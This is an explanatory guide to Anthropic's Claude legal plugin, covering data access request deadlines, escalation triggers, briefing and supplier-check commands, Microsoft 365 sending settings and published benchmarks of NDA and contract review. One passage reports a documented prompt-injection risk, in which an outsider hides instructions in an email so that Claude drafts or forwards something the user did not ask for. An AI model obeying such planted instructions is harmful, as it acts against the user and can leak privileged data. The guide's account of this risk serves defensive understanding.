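The GDPR sets no deadline for the acknowledgment itself. Irish guidance recommends sending one so that both sides know when the clock started, as Mondaq's *Access requests regulators elevate the threshold of compliance* reports. Orchard might send this the same day:

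> **Subject:** Your data access request, reference DSR-2026-014
>
> Dear Aoife Byrne,
>
> On 12 May 2026 we received your request for a copy of the personal data that Orchard Software holds about you. We are handling it under the General Data Protection Regulation.
>
> We will send you a full answer as soon as we can, and by 12 June 2026 at the latest. If your request proves complex and we need longer, we will write to you before that date and explain why.
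>
> Please reply to this email if you have any questions. You also have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.
>
> Privacy team, Orchard Software

The analyst should check the date in the second paragraph, because Claude may get it wrong. In Anthropic's *Compliance Skill*, which Claude can also use for data requests, the GDPR deadline is 30 days with a possible extension of 60. The law counts in months:

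| Event | Under the GDPR | With Anthropic's day count |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard receives the request | 12 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| Answer due | 12 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| Answer due with the full extension | 12 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 |

The difference is harmless here because Claude's dates would be early, but in February it could make Orchard late. A request that arrives on 1 February 2027 needs an answer by 1 March, but 30 days would run until 3 March. A team can avoid the problem by writing "one calendar month from receipt" into its template.

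Identity checks can also make it unclear when the deadline starts. According to Claeys & Engels, if a company needs to verify who the requester is, the month begins only after it has done so. In the May suite, Anthropic's more cautious *dsar-response* starts the clock on receipt unless the applicable law provides otherwise, and Claude tells the requester that the check doesn't pause it. Orchard can safely work to the earlier date.

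The May skill also has Claude draft two letters, an acknowledgment and a full answer. The company should send the acknowledgment within about five days. Claude must also check whether Orchard is responsible for answering the request. If Byrne were a customer of Harbour Bank and Orchard only processed her data for the bank, Orchard would probably have to forward her request to the bank.

### The same request from an employee

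Now change one fact. Byrne works in Orchard's Dublin office and has an open grievance against her manager. The analyst knows this and mentions it. Claude should no longer treat the letter as routine:

| Step | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Stop | It doesn't produce the standard acknowledgment |
| Alert | It tells the analyst that an escalation trigger applies |
| Explain | The requester is an employee with an active personnel matter, so the reply could affect the dispute |
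| Recommend | The analyst should send the request to the lawyer handling the grievance, with the 12 June deadline |
| Offer | It can prepare an acknowledgment marked for counsel's review only |

The lawyer has more to consider than the analyst did. Byrne's data may include her manager's emails about her, complaints from colleagues, and advice from Orchard's own lawyers. Byrne might use what she receives to support the grievance or a later claim.

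Escalating the request changes who writes the answer, but Orchard still has one month to respond. The lawyer can keep the delay small by approving the acknowledgment the same day and taking longer over the data. Orchard can't refuse the request on the grounds that Byrne may be looking for evidence. According to BDK Advokati's *Key points from EDPB’s guidelines on the right of access*, which draws on the draft guidance that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in January 2022, a company may not make access depend on the requester's motive, and the requester doesn't have to give one.

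The European Commission proposal that would lengthen the GDPR's breach deadline could also weaken the rule on motive. It would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that campaigns against the proposal.

### Facts that Claude doesn't have

Claude stopped in the second case because the analyst told it about the grievance. Suppose the analyst has never heard of Byrne, who writes from a private address, asks for "all my personal data", and doesn't mention her job or the dispute. Claude would probably give the analyst the same friendly acknowledgment as before.

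This is more likely because, in the May copy, Claude checks for triggers before it asks for details. It asks for the requester's name and contact information, the type of request, the data involved, the applicable law and the deadline. Anthropic includes no question about employment, disputes, age or litigation holds, and doesn't tell Claude to search other systems for that information.

Connectors solve only part of the problem. A later copy of Anthropic's connector list covers email, calendars, chat, file storage, project trackers, electronic signatures and contract management, but no personnel system. Claude might find the grievance in an email or chat, but it can search only what the analyst is allowed to open. Companies usually limit who can see records of personnel disputes, so a search through the analyst's account is unlikely to find the grievance.

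Claude can recognise some triggers from the message alone, such as a subpoena, a regulator's letterhead or a threat to sue. But it can't tell from a supplier's polite question that purchasing is renegotiating the contract, or that the team has never dealt with such a question before.

A missed trigger can do the most harm when someone asks a company to delete data. If Orchard erases records that a litigation hold covers, it may destroy evidence. Courts can penalise the company for that or assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to it. A late or clumsy acknowledgment is much easier to correct.

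Claude ends its output with an "escalation check", which may confirm that it detected no triggers. A busy user could take this as proof that there are none, when Claude has considered only the facts in front of it. A team can reduce the risk by adding questions to its template:

```
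## Data subject requests: ask before checking triggers
- Is the requester a current or former employee?
  If so, has HR confirmed that there is no open matter?
- Is the requester in any dispute with us?
- Does a litigation hold cover this person's data?
- Could the requester be under 18?
If any answer reveals a trigger or is "don't know",
stop and send the request to privacy counsel.
```

The "don't know" rule is important because it makes a missing fact a reason to stop. Someone still has to ask HR and the litigation team, and a company with hundreds of requests a month may need to give the privacy team a restricted list of names to check.

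Anthropic partly does this in the May suite, which divides the work of `/respond` among specialist plugins. The privacy plugin handles data requests, and the litigation plugin handles litigation holds and subpoenas. For a data request, Claude works through the company's list of systems and asks whether a litigation hold covers the person's data. It also escalates the request if the requester "is (or might be)" suing the company. The built-in escalation triggers don't mention employees with personnel disputes, so a company would need to add them to its own escalation table.

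### Drafting and sending

In February, Claude could draft a reply but couldn't send it through Microsoft 365, the only email service among the plugin's preset connectors. The best evidence is from two months later, when Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (8 April 2026) reported that the connector had read-only access, so Claude couldn't create emails, chats or documents. The analyst would have had to copy Byrne's acknowledgment into an email.

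The May copy of the command tells Claude to offer to create a draft email if the company has connected its email. *Claude Can Now Draft Your Emails* (Vaswani, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't add the Microsoft 365 tools for writing and sending email until 7 July, so in May this couldn't yet work through Microsoft 365.

Claude now works with Outlook in two ways, but it can send email only through the Microsoft 365 connector, which the plugin uses. If an administrator turns on the connector's writing tools, Claude can draft, send and forward email from the user's account. By default it asks the user to confirm each email before sending, and it adds a hidden header that identifies the message as coming from an AI agent, according to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*. Claude can't include attachments, so it could send Byrne's acknowledgment, but Orchard would have to deliver the file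 with her data some other way.

The second is Claude for Outlook, an add-in that Anthropic announced as a public beta in *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*. The add-in has no permission to send email, so Claude places each reply in Outlook's normal compose window for the user to send. Claude learns the user's tone from their sent mail, which suits everyday replies but could make a legal notice too casual.

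Anthropic's *Use Claude for Outlook* warns that an outsider can hide instructions in an email to make Claude draft or forward something the user didn't ask for. It also advises against using the beta on mailboxes that contain privileged or regulated data, as most lawyers' mailboxes do, unless the organisation has suitable controls.

Companies that use the Microsoft 365 connector should check their settings soon. On or after 9 December 2026, Anthropic will turn on writing tools that it had blocked by default for older customers, and require a user's approval for each use, according to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*. The tools will work only if the company has also granted the necessary Microsoft permissions. An administrator can choose "Always allow" for sending email. Claude may then send email without asking anyone when it runs in "Automatically approve" mode or in some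 scheduled tasks.

That setting is a poor fit for legal correspondence. Anthropic tells Claude to show the user every draft before suggesting that anyone send it, and that check may be the last chance for someone who knows about Byrne's grievance to notice the mistake. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* shows that drafting and sending need different Microsoft permissions, so Orchard can allow the tools that create drafts and block the three that send an email, forward one or send an existing draft.

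## What else does it do in a legal team's day?

The `/brief` and `/vendor-check` commands collect information from the company's own systems about what has come in and what the company has already agreed to. Lawyers need this information before they can review a contract or answer a letter. The plugin also has two skills that help with meetings and privacy law.

Anthropic's *brief*, in a copy from May 2026, describes three modes, which a lawyer starts by typing `/brief daily`, `/brief topic` with a question, or `/brief incident` with a description of the event. If the lawyer types only `/brief`, Claude asks which mode they need.

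### The daily brief

Each morning Claude can scan up to five sources:

| Source | What Claude looks for |
|---|---|
| Email | Requests for contract or compliance help, replies from the other side in a negotiation, messages from outside counsel, legal newsletters |
| Calendar | Today's meetings that need legal preparation, and this week's deadlines |
| Chat | Overnight messages in the legal team's channels, direct requests, and mentions of words such as "NDA" or "privacy" |
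| Contract management software | Contracts awaiting review or signature, newly signed contracts, and contracts that expire within 30 days |
| Customer relationship management (CRM) software, where the sales team records its deals | Deals that will soon need a lawyer |

Claude lists urgent items first, then contracts in progress, new requests, meetings, team messages and deadlines. Every item should have a next step or a clear reason for being there.

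The 30-day window is too short for many renewals. Suppose Orchard's contract with a payroll supplier ends on 31 December and renews for a year unless Orchard gives 60 days' notice. Orchard must give notice by 1 November, but the contract doesn't enter the window until 1 December, when Orchard has already committed to another year. A calendar entry for the notice date would solve the problem, because Claude also reports the week's deadlines. A team could also change the 30 days to 120 in its own copy of the file.

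Many departments won't get the expiry scan without extra setup. Anthropic included no preset connector for contract management software in version 1.2.0 of the plugin, from May, but named Ironclad and Agiloft as products a company could add.

Lawyers can schedule the command in Cowork instead of typing it every day. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* gives a morning briefing as an example. At first, according to TechRadar, scheduled tasks ran only if the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. They now run remotely, so the brief can be ready before the lawyer opens the laptop. Anthropic warns that if a connector is set to "Always ask", a scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without it.

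Heather Stevenson, general counsel at Red Cell Partners, used to spend 45 minutes to an hour sorting email every morning, Belmont reports in *From Chat to Cowork*. Stevenson took about 15 minutes to build a Cowork briefing that scans email and Slack at 8 a.m. on weekdays, ranks the items and carries unfinished ones forward. This briefing is separate from the plugin's `/brief`, which has no instruction to carry items forward. Belmont doesn't say how long Stevenson now spends reading the summary or looking for anything it missed. Belmont works for The L Suite, a network of in-house lawyers that offers its own Claude connectors.

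### The same morning with only email connected

Suppose Orchard's commercial counsel runs `/brief daily` on a busy Tuesday. The first results column shows what Claude might report with all five sources connected, and the second with email alone:

| Heading | All sources | Email only |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Harbour Bank wants its NDA back today. Sales needs a contract change approved by noon | Harbour Bank wants its NDA back today |
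| Contract pipeline | Four contracts await review. The office cleaning contract expires in 24 days | One contract, attached to an email, awaits review |
| New requests | One data request, one NDA from sales | One data request |
| Calendar today | 3 p.m. call with Beacon Cloud: read the latest draft | No information |
| Team activity | A colleague is ill and needs cover for a hearing | No information |
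| This week's deadlines | Insurance renewal on Thursday | None found in email |
| Sources not available | None | Calendar, chat, contract management software, CRM |

The second brief is accurate, but the counsel could miss the noon deadline and arrive at the Beacon call unprepared. The only warning is in the last row. Anthropic tells Claude to note gaps "prominently", but lists them at the bottom of the daily template, where a lawyer who reads only the urgent items won't see them. A team should move the heading for gaps to the top and have Claude write "not checked" under any heading it couldn't fill.

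### What the company has already said

A topic brief brings together the company's own material on a question. Take the marketing colleague who wants to show a client's logo in a blog post within the hour. If the client is Harbour Bank, a lawyer could type `/brief topic Can we use Harbour Bank's logo?`

Claude would search Orchard's documents, email, chat and contract records. It might find a clause that requires the bank's written consent to publicity, an email in which the bank approved one press release, and an old memo on client logos. Claude would then summarise the findings in two or three sentences, set out the background and the company's current position, and list risks, gaps and next steps. The lawyer could open the clause, see that the bank's approval of the press release doesn't cover a blog post, and ask the bank for permission.

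One of the headings is "Internal Precedent", which means the company's earlier decisions and memos, not court judgments. Anthropic states that topic briefs "do not substitute for formal legal research". If a question needs current legal authority or case law, Claude should send the user to a research service such as Westlaw or Lexis, or to outside counsel. An example is whether recent trademark decisions would let Orchard show the logo without consent.

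That limit is easy to overlook because Anthropic's README calls the same function a "research brief on a specific legal question". Claude also has no instruction to leave out legal rules it remembers from its training, so a brief could mix Orchard's own records with statements of law that Claude hasn't looked up. An old memo can also be out of date, even if Claude summarises it accurately. The lawyer should check any statement of law that has no link to a current source.

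*Claude Enters the Legal Market*, a post from the plugin's launch week, also judged that specialised tools still added value for legal research. These tools have since become easier to use with Claude. In March, Dickason and Bleich announced in *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* (2026) that LexisNexis had built the plugin into its research product. In May, Anthropic added connectors to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which draws on Westlaw, and to CourtListener, a collection of American court opinions. But research services aren't among the sources listed for a topic brief, so a lawyer who has connected one should ask Claude to use it.

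### After a data breach

The incident brief is for events such as a data breach, a threatened lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. Suppose Beacon Cloud emails Orchard at 9 a.m. on Monday to report that an intruder has copied Orchard's customer data. With `/brief incident`, Claude searches for:

- emails and chat messages about the breach;
- Orchard's response plan, policies and insurance cover;
- meetings that colleagues have already scheduled;
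- affected contracts, including any indemnities and insurance requirements.

Claude arranges what it finds into a timeline, a list of relevant agreements and contacts, an account of what staff have done so far, and a ranked list of actions. It should immediately flag any duty to preserve evidence and recommend outside counsel if the matter is significant. It marks the brief as privileged where appropriate, but the label alone doesn't make a document privileged, so the lawyer still has to control who receives it.

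Claude should also flag notification deadlines. Under the GDPR, Orchard has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to notify the regulator. If Monday's email was the first warning, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday. But if Claude finds a chat message from 9 a.m. on Saturday in which Beacon's engineer told Orchard's support desk about the theft, the deadline might be 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Claude can put both messages in the timeline, but a lawyer has to decide when Orchard became aware.

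Anthropic wants Claude to produce this brief quickly, even if it is incomplete, so Claude reports two kinds of gap. "Information Gaps" lists facts that still need to be established, such as how many customers the breach affects. "Sources Checked" lists the systems Claude searched and those it couldn't. If only email is connected, Claude might not find Harbour Bank's contract, which could give Orchard just 24 hours to warn the bank. The brief also shows when Claude prepared it, which helps because a version from Monday morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

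### Existing agreements with a supplier

When a colleague wants to buy something from a supplier, the legal team first needs to know what the two companies have already signed. The lawyer types `/vendor-check Beacon Cloud`. Following Anthropic's *vendor-check*, in a copy from May 2026, Claude allows for different names, such as "AWS" and "Amazon Web Services", and asks which company the user means if the name is ambiguous. It then searches in this order:

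| System | What Claude searches |
|---|---|
| Contract management software | Current agreements, amendments, agreements in negotiation, and agreements that expired in the last 3 years |
| CRM | The supplier's record and its legal contacts |
| Email | Contract messages from the last 6 months, attached agreements and negotiation threads |
| Document storage | Signed agreements, drafts and background checks |
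| Chat | Contract requests, legal questions and discussions from the last 3 months |

For each agreement, Claude reports the type, status, dates, renewal terms, amendments, and key terms such as the liability cap and governing law. It highlights any agreement that expires within 90 days, so it would have flagged Orchard's payroll contract in time if someone had checked that supplier.

Claude also checks for missing documents: an NDA, a master services agreement with the general terms, statements of work for particular jobs, a service level agreement, a DPA and an insurance certificate. If Beacon handles personal data under a master agreement but there is no DPA on file, Claude should flag the gap.

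In this report, "missing" may mean only that Claude didn't find the document. Without contract management software, Claude suggests checking the company's contract records by hand, and without email, it suggests a search such as "Beacon Cloud NDA". Belmont says Shaun Sethna, chief legal officer of The L Suite, tracked contracts in a spreadsheet of file names, dates and links. In a department like his, Claude's answer would depend on whether it could open the spreadsheet and the linked files.

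The three-year limit can hide duties that still apply. Suppose an NDA with Beacon expired in June 2022, but its confidentiality duties last until June 2027. Anthropic tells Claude to flag expired agreements with surviving duties, but by December 2026 this one is too old to appear in the search of contract records. Claude would find it only if a copy turned up elsewhere, such as in document storage.

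Anthropic goes too far in its README when it promises that the user will "know immediately" whether a new NDA is necessary. An existing NDA may protect only information shared for one project, and Claude isn't required to report the NDA's permitted purpose. Anthropic is more careful in the command's instructions, where it calls for a lawyer to verify the report against the original documents.

### Preparing for meetings

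The daily brief can show that a meeting needs preparation, and Anthropic's `meeting-briefing` skill handles that preparation. In a copy from August 2026, the skill has five steps: identify the meeting, decide what preparation it needs, gather information, write the briefing, and list what Claude couldn't find or verify. It covers eight kinds of meeting, from supplier calls to litigation, with extra sections for deal reviews, board meetings and meetings with regulators.

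For the 3 p.m. call with Beacon, Claude would look up the people attending and any meetings with them in the last three months. It would also gather the draft contract, recent emails and tasks left over from earlier calls. The briefing could include this:

| Part of the briefing | Entry |
|---|---|
| Your role | Negotiator |
| Open issue | Beacon offers a liability cap of six months' fees |
| Talking point | A cap of 12 months' fees is common for cloud services |
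| Question to raise | Will Beacon accept a higher cap for data breaches? |
| Red line | No contract without a DPA |
| Preparation gap | Beacon's insurance certificate could not be found |

Claude also fills in a "key interests" column for each participant. Claude may base these entries on only a few emails, so the lawyer should treat them as guesses.

After the meeting, Claude helps turn the lawyer's notes into a list of tasks. Each task needs one named owner, a specific date and a precise description, such as "Send redline of Section 4.2 to counterparty counsel". Anthropic recommends daily checks on high-priority tasks, but the lawyer has to request or schedule them.

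Anthropic advises sending the tasks to all participants, which could hurt Orchard in this negotiation because the participants include Beacon. If the list contains "ask the general counsel to approve a six-month cap", Beacon learns that Orchard may give way. The lawyer should keep a private list for Orchard and send Beacon only the tasks that concern both companies.

### Privacy compliance

The `compliance` skill, as Anthropic first released it in January 2026, is a reference guide to privacy law. It summarises the GDPR and California's main privacy law in some detail, and gives a line each to the laws of seven other jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and the United Kingdom. Claude uses it to review data processing agreements, handle data requests and advise on transfers of data abroad. The deadlines it lists for California, which differ from Europe's, are 10 business days to acknowledge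 a request and 45 calendar days to answer it, with a possible extension of another 45.

Most of the practical help is in the checklist for DPAs. If Beacon sends one, Claude can look for these common faults:

| Fault | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| Beacon can bring in subcontractors without telling Orchard | Require notice and a right to object |
| Beacon has more than 72 hours to report a breach | Require notice within 24–48 hours |
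| Orchard has no right to audit, or receives only outside auditors' reports | Accept a recognised security report, plus a right to audit when there is cause |
| No deadline for deleting data | Require deletion 30–90 days after the contract ends |
| No stated location for the data | Require Beacon to disclose it |
| Outdated standard clauses for transfers out of Europe | Require the EU's 2021 version |

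The skill recommends a shorter deadline for breach notices than the sample playbook, which accepts 72 hours. If Beacon offers 60 hours, its DPA meets the playbook's standard but not the skill's recommended position. Orchard should put the skill's shorter deadline in its playbook, since it needs time to investigate before it reports to the regulator.

Anthropic's launch description said the plugin could "track compliance", but the skill doesn't monitor the law by itself. For monitoring, it recommends subscribing to regulators' newsletters, following legal publications and keeping a calendar of deadlines. A scheduled Cowork task could search for changes weekly. The skill's summaries of the law are fixed text, and Anthropic tells users to verify current requirements with authoritative sources.

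By May, Anthropic had expanded the skill into a command for reviewing new projects, which product counsel had lacked at launch. With *compliance-check*, a colleague describes a plan, such as adding fingerprint login to an app, and Claude lists the laws that apply, the requirements, the risks and the approvals needed. Roman Perchyts, general counsel at the software company airSlate, used the May suite to build a similar tool that reads product teams' requests on Slack and prepares a memo before he opens the message.

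Claude's overall answer is "proceed", "proceed with conditions" or "requires further review". There is no "do not proceed" option, so Claude would probably mark even a plainly unlawful plan as needing further review. Anthropic's examples include cash rewards for referrals and customer testimonials in advertisements, but the built-in guidance covers only privacy. For advertising rules, Claude has to rely on its general knowledge or on sources the user provides, and a specialist should check the answer before the campaign starts.

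## How well does it work, and what do users report?

Anthropic has published no accuracy figure for the February plugin in its launch post or on its product pages, though its page for legal teams describes Claude as "tested on contract review." The best outside evidence comes from a competitor's test and a study of NDA checks in Cowork. In both, Claude did useful work but missed or misjudged points that the playbook covered.

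The Claude model that runs the plugin has changed several times since the launch. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable public model in early February. Anthropic named Opus 4.7 when it released the May suite, and by October researchers were testing Opus 5.5. A lawyer who runs `/triage-nda` today gets the same colour rules with a newer model, so a test from February can't show how well the command works now.

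The choice of model can make a large difference, even within one generation. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested two Claude models in Cowork with the same playbook and the same four NDAs. Sonnet 4.6 made 39 mistakes in 160 decisions, and Opus 4.6 made 24.

### A competitor's three tests of the plugin

The most detailed test of the plugin itself came out ten days after the launch. Jim Wagner works for The Contract Network (TCN), which sells contract software for clinical research. Wagner (2026), in *Before the market declared SaaS dead, it should have tested Anthropic's new tools first*, compared the plugin with TCN's own product and acknowledged the company's interest in the result. The comparison counted the substantive changes each system made to a document:

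| Document | Claude's instructions | Claude's changes | TCN's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA for the sale of a company | The plugin's built-in skill | About 6 | More than 50 |
| The same NDA | TCN's playbook | About 30 | About 45 |
| Clinical trial agreement | TCN's playbook | 11 | 163 |

In the first test, Claude left eight of the NDA's fifteen sections untouched and mostly added comments that explained the issues. With TCN's playbook, it made about five times as many changes and covered most of the buyer's main protections. It still missed several of the playbook's points, including an exception for the buyer's lenders and a limit on transferring the agreement. Claude also tended to add new sections at the end, where the other side can easily spot and reject them, while TCN's software worked the same protections into existing sentences.

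The third document was a contract under which a research institution runs a trial for a sponsor, such as a drug company. Claude made small edits, such as changing "immediately" to "promptly" and raising an insurance figure. It didn't add the restrictions on the sponsor's use of patient data that the playbook required. The playbook also called for a shorter maximum delay before the researchers could publish. TCN's software cut that delay from 90 days to 45, but Claude left it unchanged. Of the contract's thirty sections, TCN had the stronger edit in twenty-two and Claude in one, where it flagged a problem with an intellectual property licence that TCN had missed. The other seven were comparable or mixed.

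These counts probably exaggerate the difference in quality. A lawyer who makes fifty changes to an NDA hasn't necessarily done better than one who makes six, and Anthropic tells Claude not to slow a negotiation with aggressive proposals. TCN also wrote the playbook for the second and third tests, in a format designed for AI. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the section-by-section verdicts, and TCN's staff reviewed them. The omissions in the trial agreement are stronger evidence than the totals, because Wagner names the clauses and states what the playbook required for each.

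Wagner doesn't name the model that ran the plugin and didn't test Claude without the plugin. Claude alone, with the same playbook, might have produced the same 11 changes, or fewer, so the tests can't show how much Anthropic's instructions help. Wagner reports many omissions by Claude but no invented clauses or facts.

The tests also provide little evidence about triage, because Wagner counted edits and didn't score the colour ratings. The first NDA barred the buyer from hiring the target company's staff for three years. TCN's software shortened the ban to eighteen months and added exceptions, while Claude left the wording alone. For triage, it matters more whether Claude would have rated the NDA red and sent it to a lawyer, as the plugin's rules require for such a clause.

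Other early testers reported impressions but no measurements. MacSparky's *A (Retired) Lawyer's Take on Claude's Legal Plugin* (2026), by a lawyer with 30 years in practice, found Claude did a "surprisingly decent job" of flagging problems in a contract. The lawyer expected an experienced attorney to notice things Claude would miss.

### NDA checks in Cowork

The study by Malik and colleagues examines a task closer to triage. They work for Fujitsu's research arm in India and had access to one company's playbook, with 95 NDA policies, and five of its real agreements. The company's legal team had verified whether each agreement complied with each policy.

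For the Cowork test, the researchers picked 40 of the policies at random and left out one NDA that they couldn't share. They saved the policies as `legal.local.md`, put that file in a folder with the NDA being reviewed, and asked Claude to check the agreement against every policy. The plugin reads its playbook from a file with the same name, but the researchers don't mention installing the plugin, so Claude may have worked without the triage skill.

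| Result | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 121 of 160 (75.6%) | 136 of 160 (85.0%) |
| Average F1 score for violations | 52.6% | 65.4% |

The F1 score combines the share of real violations that Claude found with the share of its flags that were correct. It is more informative than accuracy here because most clauses complied with the playbook. On the full set of five NDAs and 95 policies, a reviewer who approved everything would have been right 86.5 percent of the time without finding any violations.

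The published scores imply that Opus 4.6 correctly flagged 27 violations and made 24 mistakes, but they don't show how many mistakes were missed violations rather than false alarms. The difference matters for triage because a false alarm sends a good NDA to a lawyer, while a missed violation may let a bad one through.

Malik and colleagues measured missed violations and false flags separately for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Across four prompt styles, it found 56 to 96 percent of the violations, depending on the NDA and the prompt. At most half of its flags were correct, and on one NDA fewer than one in five were. Claude may err differently, but the results suggest that a model can flag far too much and still miss real problems.

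GPT-4.1 also gave different answers to the same question. The researchers ran each check ten times, at the setting that should produce the least variation. GPT-4.1 answered 76.1 percent of the checks correctly in an average run, but only 69.1 percent correctly in all ten. The researchers didn't repeat the Cowork test. A legal team can run the same NDA through `/triage-nda` several times to see whether the colour changes.

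Wagner attributes Claude's omissions to reading the whole contract and playbook in a single pass. TCN's software checks each playbook position separately, so it can't skip one. Wagner's explanation is plausible for the trial agreement, but separate checks may not be enough. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 score of only about 42 percent even when it received one policy at a time with the full NDA.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 84.4 percent when the researchers added an exact rule to each policy. A team could do the same in its own playbook by replacing "the confidentiality period should be reasonable" with "flag any period longer than five years after the agreement ends".

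Malik and colleagues also have an interest in the comparison because they built a competing system. It turns each policy into a formal rule, has a language model answer narrow questions about the contract, and applies the rule automatically. Using the older Sonnet 4.5, it reached 87.1 percent accuracy on the same 160 decisions, only slightly above Opus 4.6 in Cowork. They also found that long documents sometimes hit Cowork's session limits, so a team with a long playbook may have to split it into batches.

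### Why wrong green ratings matter most

A lawyer can correct a wrong yellow rating, but staff may sign a wrongly green NDA without any further check.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 NDAs a year, Claude rates 600 of them green, and staff sign those without a lawyer. If 2 percent of the green ratings are wrong, the company signs 12 flawed agreements that no lawyer has seen:

| Wrong green ratings | Flawed NDAs signed in a year |
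|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 12 |
| 5% | 30 |

These rates are illustrative because nobody has published a measured rate for the plugin. Most of the 12 agreements might never cause trouble, but one could contain a promise not to recruit a large customer's employees, and the company might learn of it only when the customer complains.

A defective NDA is most likely to be rated green when it has only one defect, because catching any defect is enough to prevent a green rating. Suppose Claude catches each defect 80 percent of the time, and that missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another. It would miss a single defect 20 percent of the time, but would miss all three defects in an NDA less than 1 percent of the time. Harbour Bank's form, with its hiring restriction, is therefore more dangerous to Orchard Software than a form with many defects.

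If Claude wrongly flags each of the ten criteria 5 percent of the time, about 40 percent of good NDAs will fail at least one. Reviewing those NDAs unnecessarily would then take up much of the time the lawyers hoped to save.

Some defects are harder for a language model to find than others. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) describes five kinds of check that general-purpose models often get wrong:

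- confirming the exact wording of a clause;
- comparing a number with a limit, such as a five-year maximum for confidentiality;
- following references to other clauses or documents;
- applying a rule with several conditions when the contract meets only one;
- noticing that a required statement is missing.

Several of these matter for NDAs. For example, Claude has to notice a missing carveout and compare the survival period with the playbook. One of LegalOn's rules required an NDA to define the parties' purpose for sharing information. LegalOn says models tended to treat the existence of an NDA as proof of a purpose, even when the agreement never stated one.

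LegalOn sells contract review software, and its benchmark ranked that software first. The company compared 11 systems in 3,282 pairs of reviews and had another language model choose the better review in each pair. LegalOn found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest general-purpose model it tested. The results show which reviews the judging model preferred, so they don't give a team an error rate to put in the table above.

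*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of contract risk. It used a more relevant measure, which was how often a model wrongly answered that a contract had no related clause. In triage, a model that made this mistake could miss a non-compete clause and leave the NDA rated green.

A company can measure how often its own green ratings are wrong, but a handful of old NDAs won't be enough. If 2 percent of green ratings are wrong, a lawyer who checks five green NDAs has a 90 percent chance of finding no mistakes. The lawyer would have to read about 150 randomly chosen green NDAs and find no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2 percent. A department that receives 100 NDAs a year can't collect that many quickly, though it can include older agreements.

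### Redlines compared with a lawyer's work

In April 2026, the contract software company Ivo compared its own product with Claude for Word and a senior lawyer from one of the 25 largest American law firms. Each reviewed the same 19 real contracts, which included NDAs, general services agreements and data processing agreements. Three technology lawyers scored the results without knowing who had produced them. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) reports these averages out of 10:

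| Reviewer | Score |
|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4.56 |
| Ivo | 4.52 |
| Claude for Word, with Opus 4.6 | 3.50 |

The judges scored how well each reviewer spotted issues, made precise edits, kept the formatting, wrote comments and chose the right position for the client. Claude was furthest behind Ivo on precise edits and judgement. The lawyer also scored below 5, so the judges were strict, and Claude's score of 3.50 does not mean it got 65 percent of the work wrong.

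The lawyer took about 10 hours, or roughly half an hour per contract. Ivo averaged 2 minutes and 45 seconds per contract, according to Leong in *Independent benchmark study*, a post on Ivo's blog. A lawyer who spent 15 minutes correcting a software draft of similar quality would still finish sooner than one who started from scratch.

Ivo commissioned the study, which it calls independent, and benefits from the result. The testers gave Claude the playbook in an ordinary prompt instead of using the February plugin, which adds Anthropic's instructions on clause types, priorities and fallback positions. Those instructions might have improved Claude's score but would not necessarily have fixed its weakness in precise editing, which Wagner also observed.

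Language models have done better when they write a clause from scratch. In a study of 30 drafting tasks reported by LawNext (2025), the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced reliable work 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best human lawyer. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the 13 tools tested. But to redline a contract, Claude also has to notice which clauses need to change.

Teams that run the plugin on a smaller model to save money should review even its draft wording with extra care. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) graded thousands of clauses from cheap, fast models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on a legal risk scale from 1 to 5. Across all the models, 36.3 percent of the clauses scored 3 and 22.9 percent scored 4. Many of these clauses looked professional but were ambiguous, incomplete or possibly unenforceable.

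### Tests of newer models

Claude has improved since February, but the newer results come from different tasks. In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, published results from a benchmark that tests AI agents on whole legal assignments. Opus 4.6 passed 4.2 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 7.1 percent, the highest score of any model Harvey tested.

The percentages are low partly because an agent has to meet every criterion to pass a task. If a task has 50 independent criteria and the agent has a 95 percent chance of meeting each one, it will pass less than 8 percent of the time. A lawyer could still find most of the failed drafts useful, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how much work Claude can save.

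Redlines also caused a problem for the graders, which are language models. When Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran Harvey's benchmark, it found that the graders needed access to the tracked changes in Word files to judge inserted and deleted text, and it corrected the problem. A company that uses one AI model to check another's redlines could run into the same problem.

*XLaw-JP-27B*, a Japanese study from October 2026, includes results for Opus 5.5. The researchers used the Japanese government's model contracts, including NDAs and licences, and built checklists from the official commentary. Opus 5.5 covered 47.5 percent of the points in contract review but scored 97.8 percent in drafting. It also graded the answers, including its own, which makes the drafting score less convincing.

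The review score is less alarming than it looks because the checklists emphasised start-ups' concerns, such as how a clause might affect a later sale or stock market listing. A general review might reasonably leave some of these out. A playbook tells Claude which points matter to the company, so Claude has less to work out for itself. But a playbook can't help with risks the company didn't think of, and this result suggests that even a recent model may miss them.

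Models also struggle with final proofreading. *ContractScrub*, a benchmark that experienced lawyers built by hand, tests whether a model can find wrong cross-references, misused definitions and inconsistent wording. Only one leading model found more than 60 percent of the errors, averaged across error types. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a language model for professional work, reports that further training raised the model's ContractScrub score from 40.9 to 56.3 percent. The paper lists ContractScrub as its own institution's benchmark.

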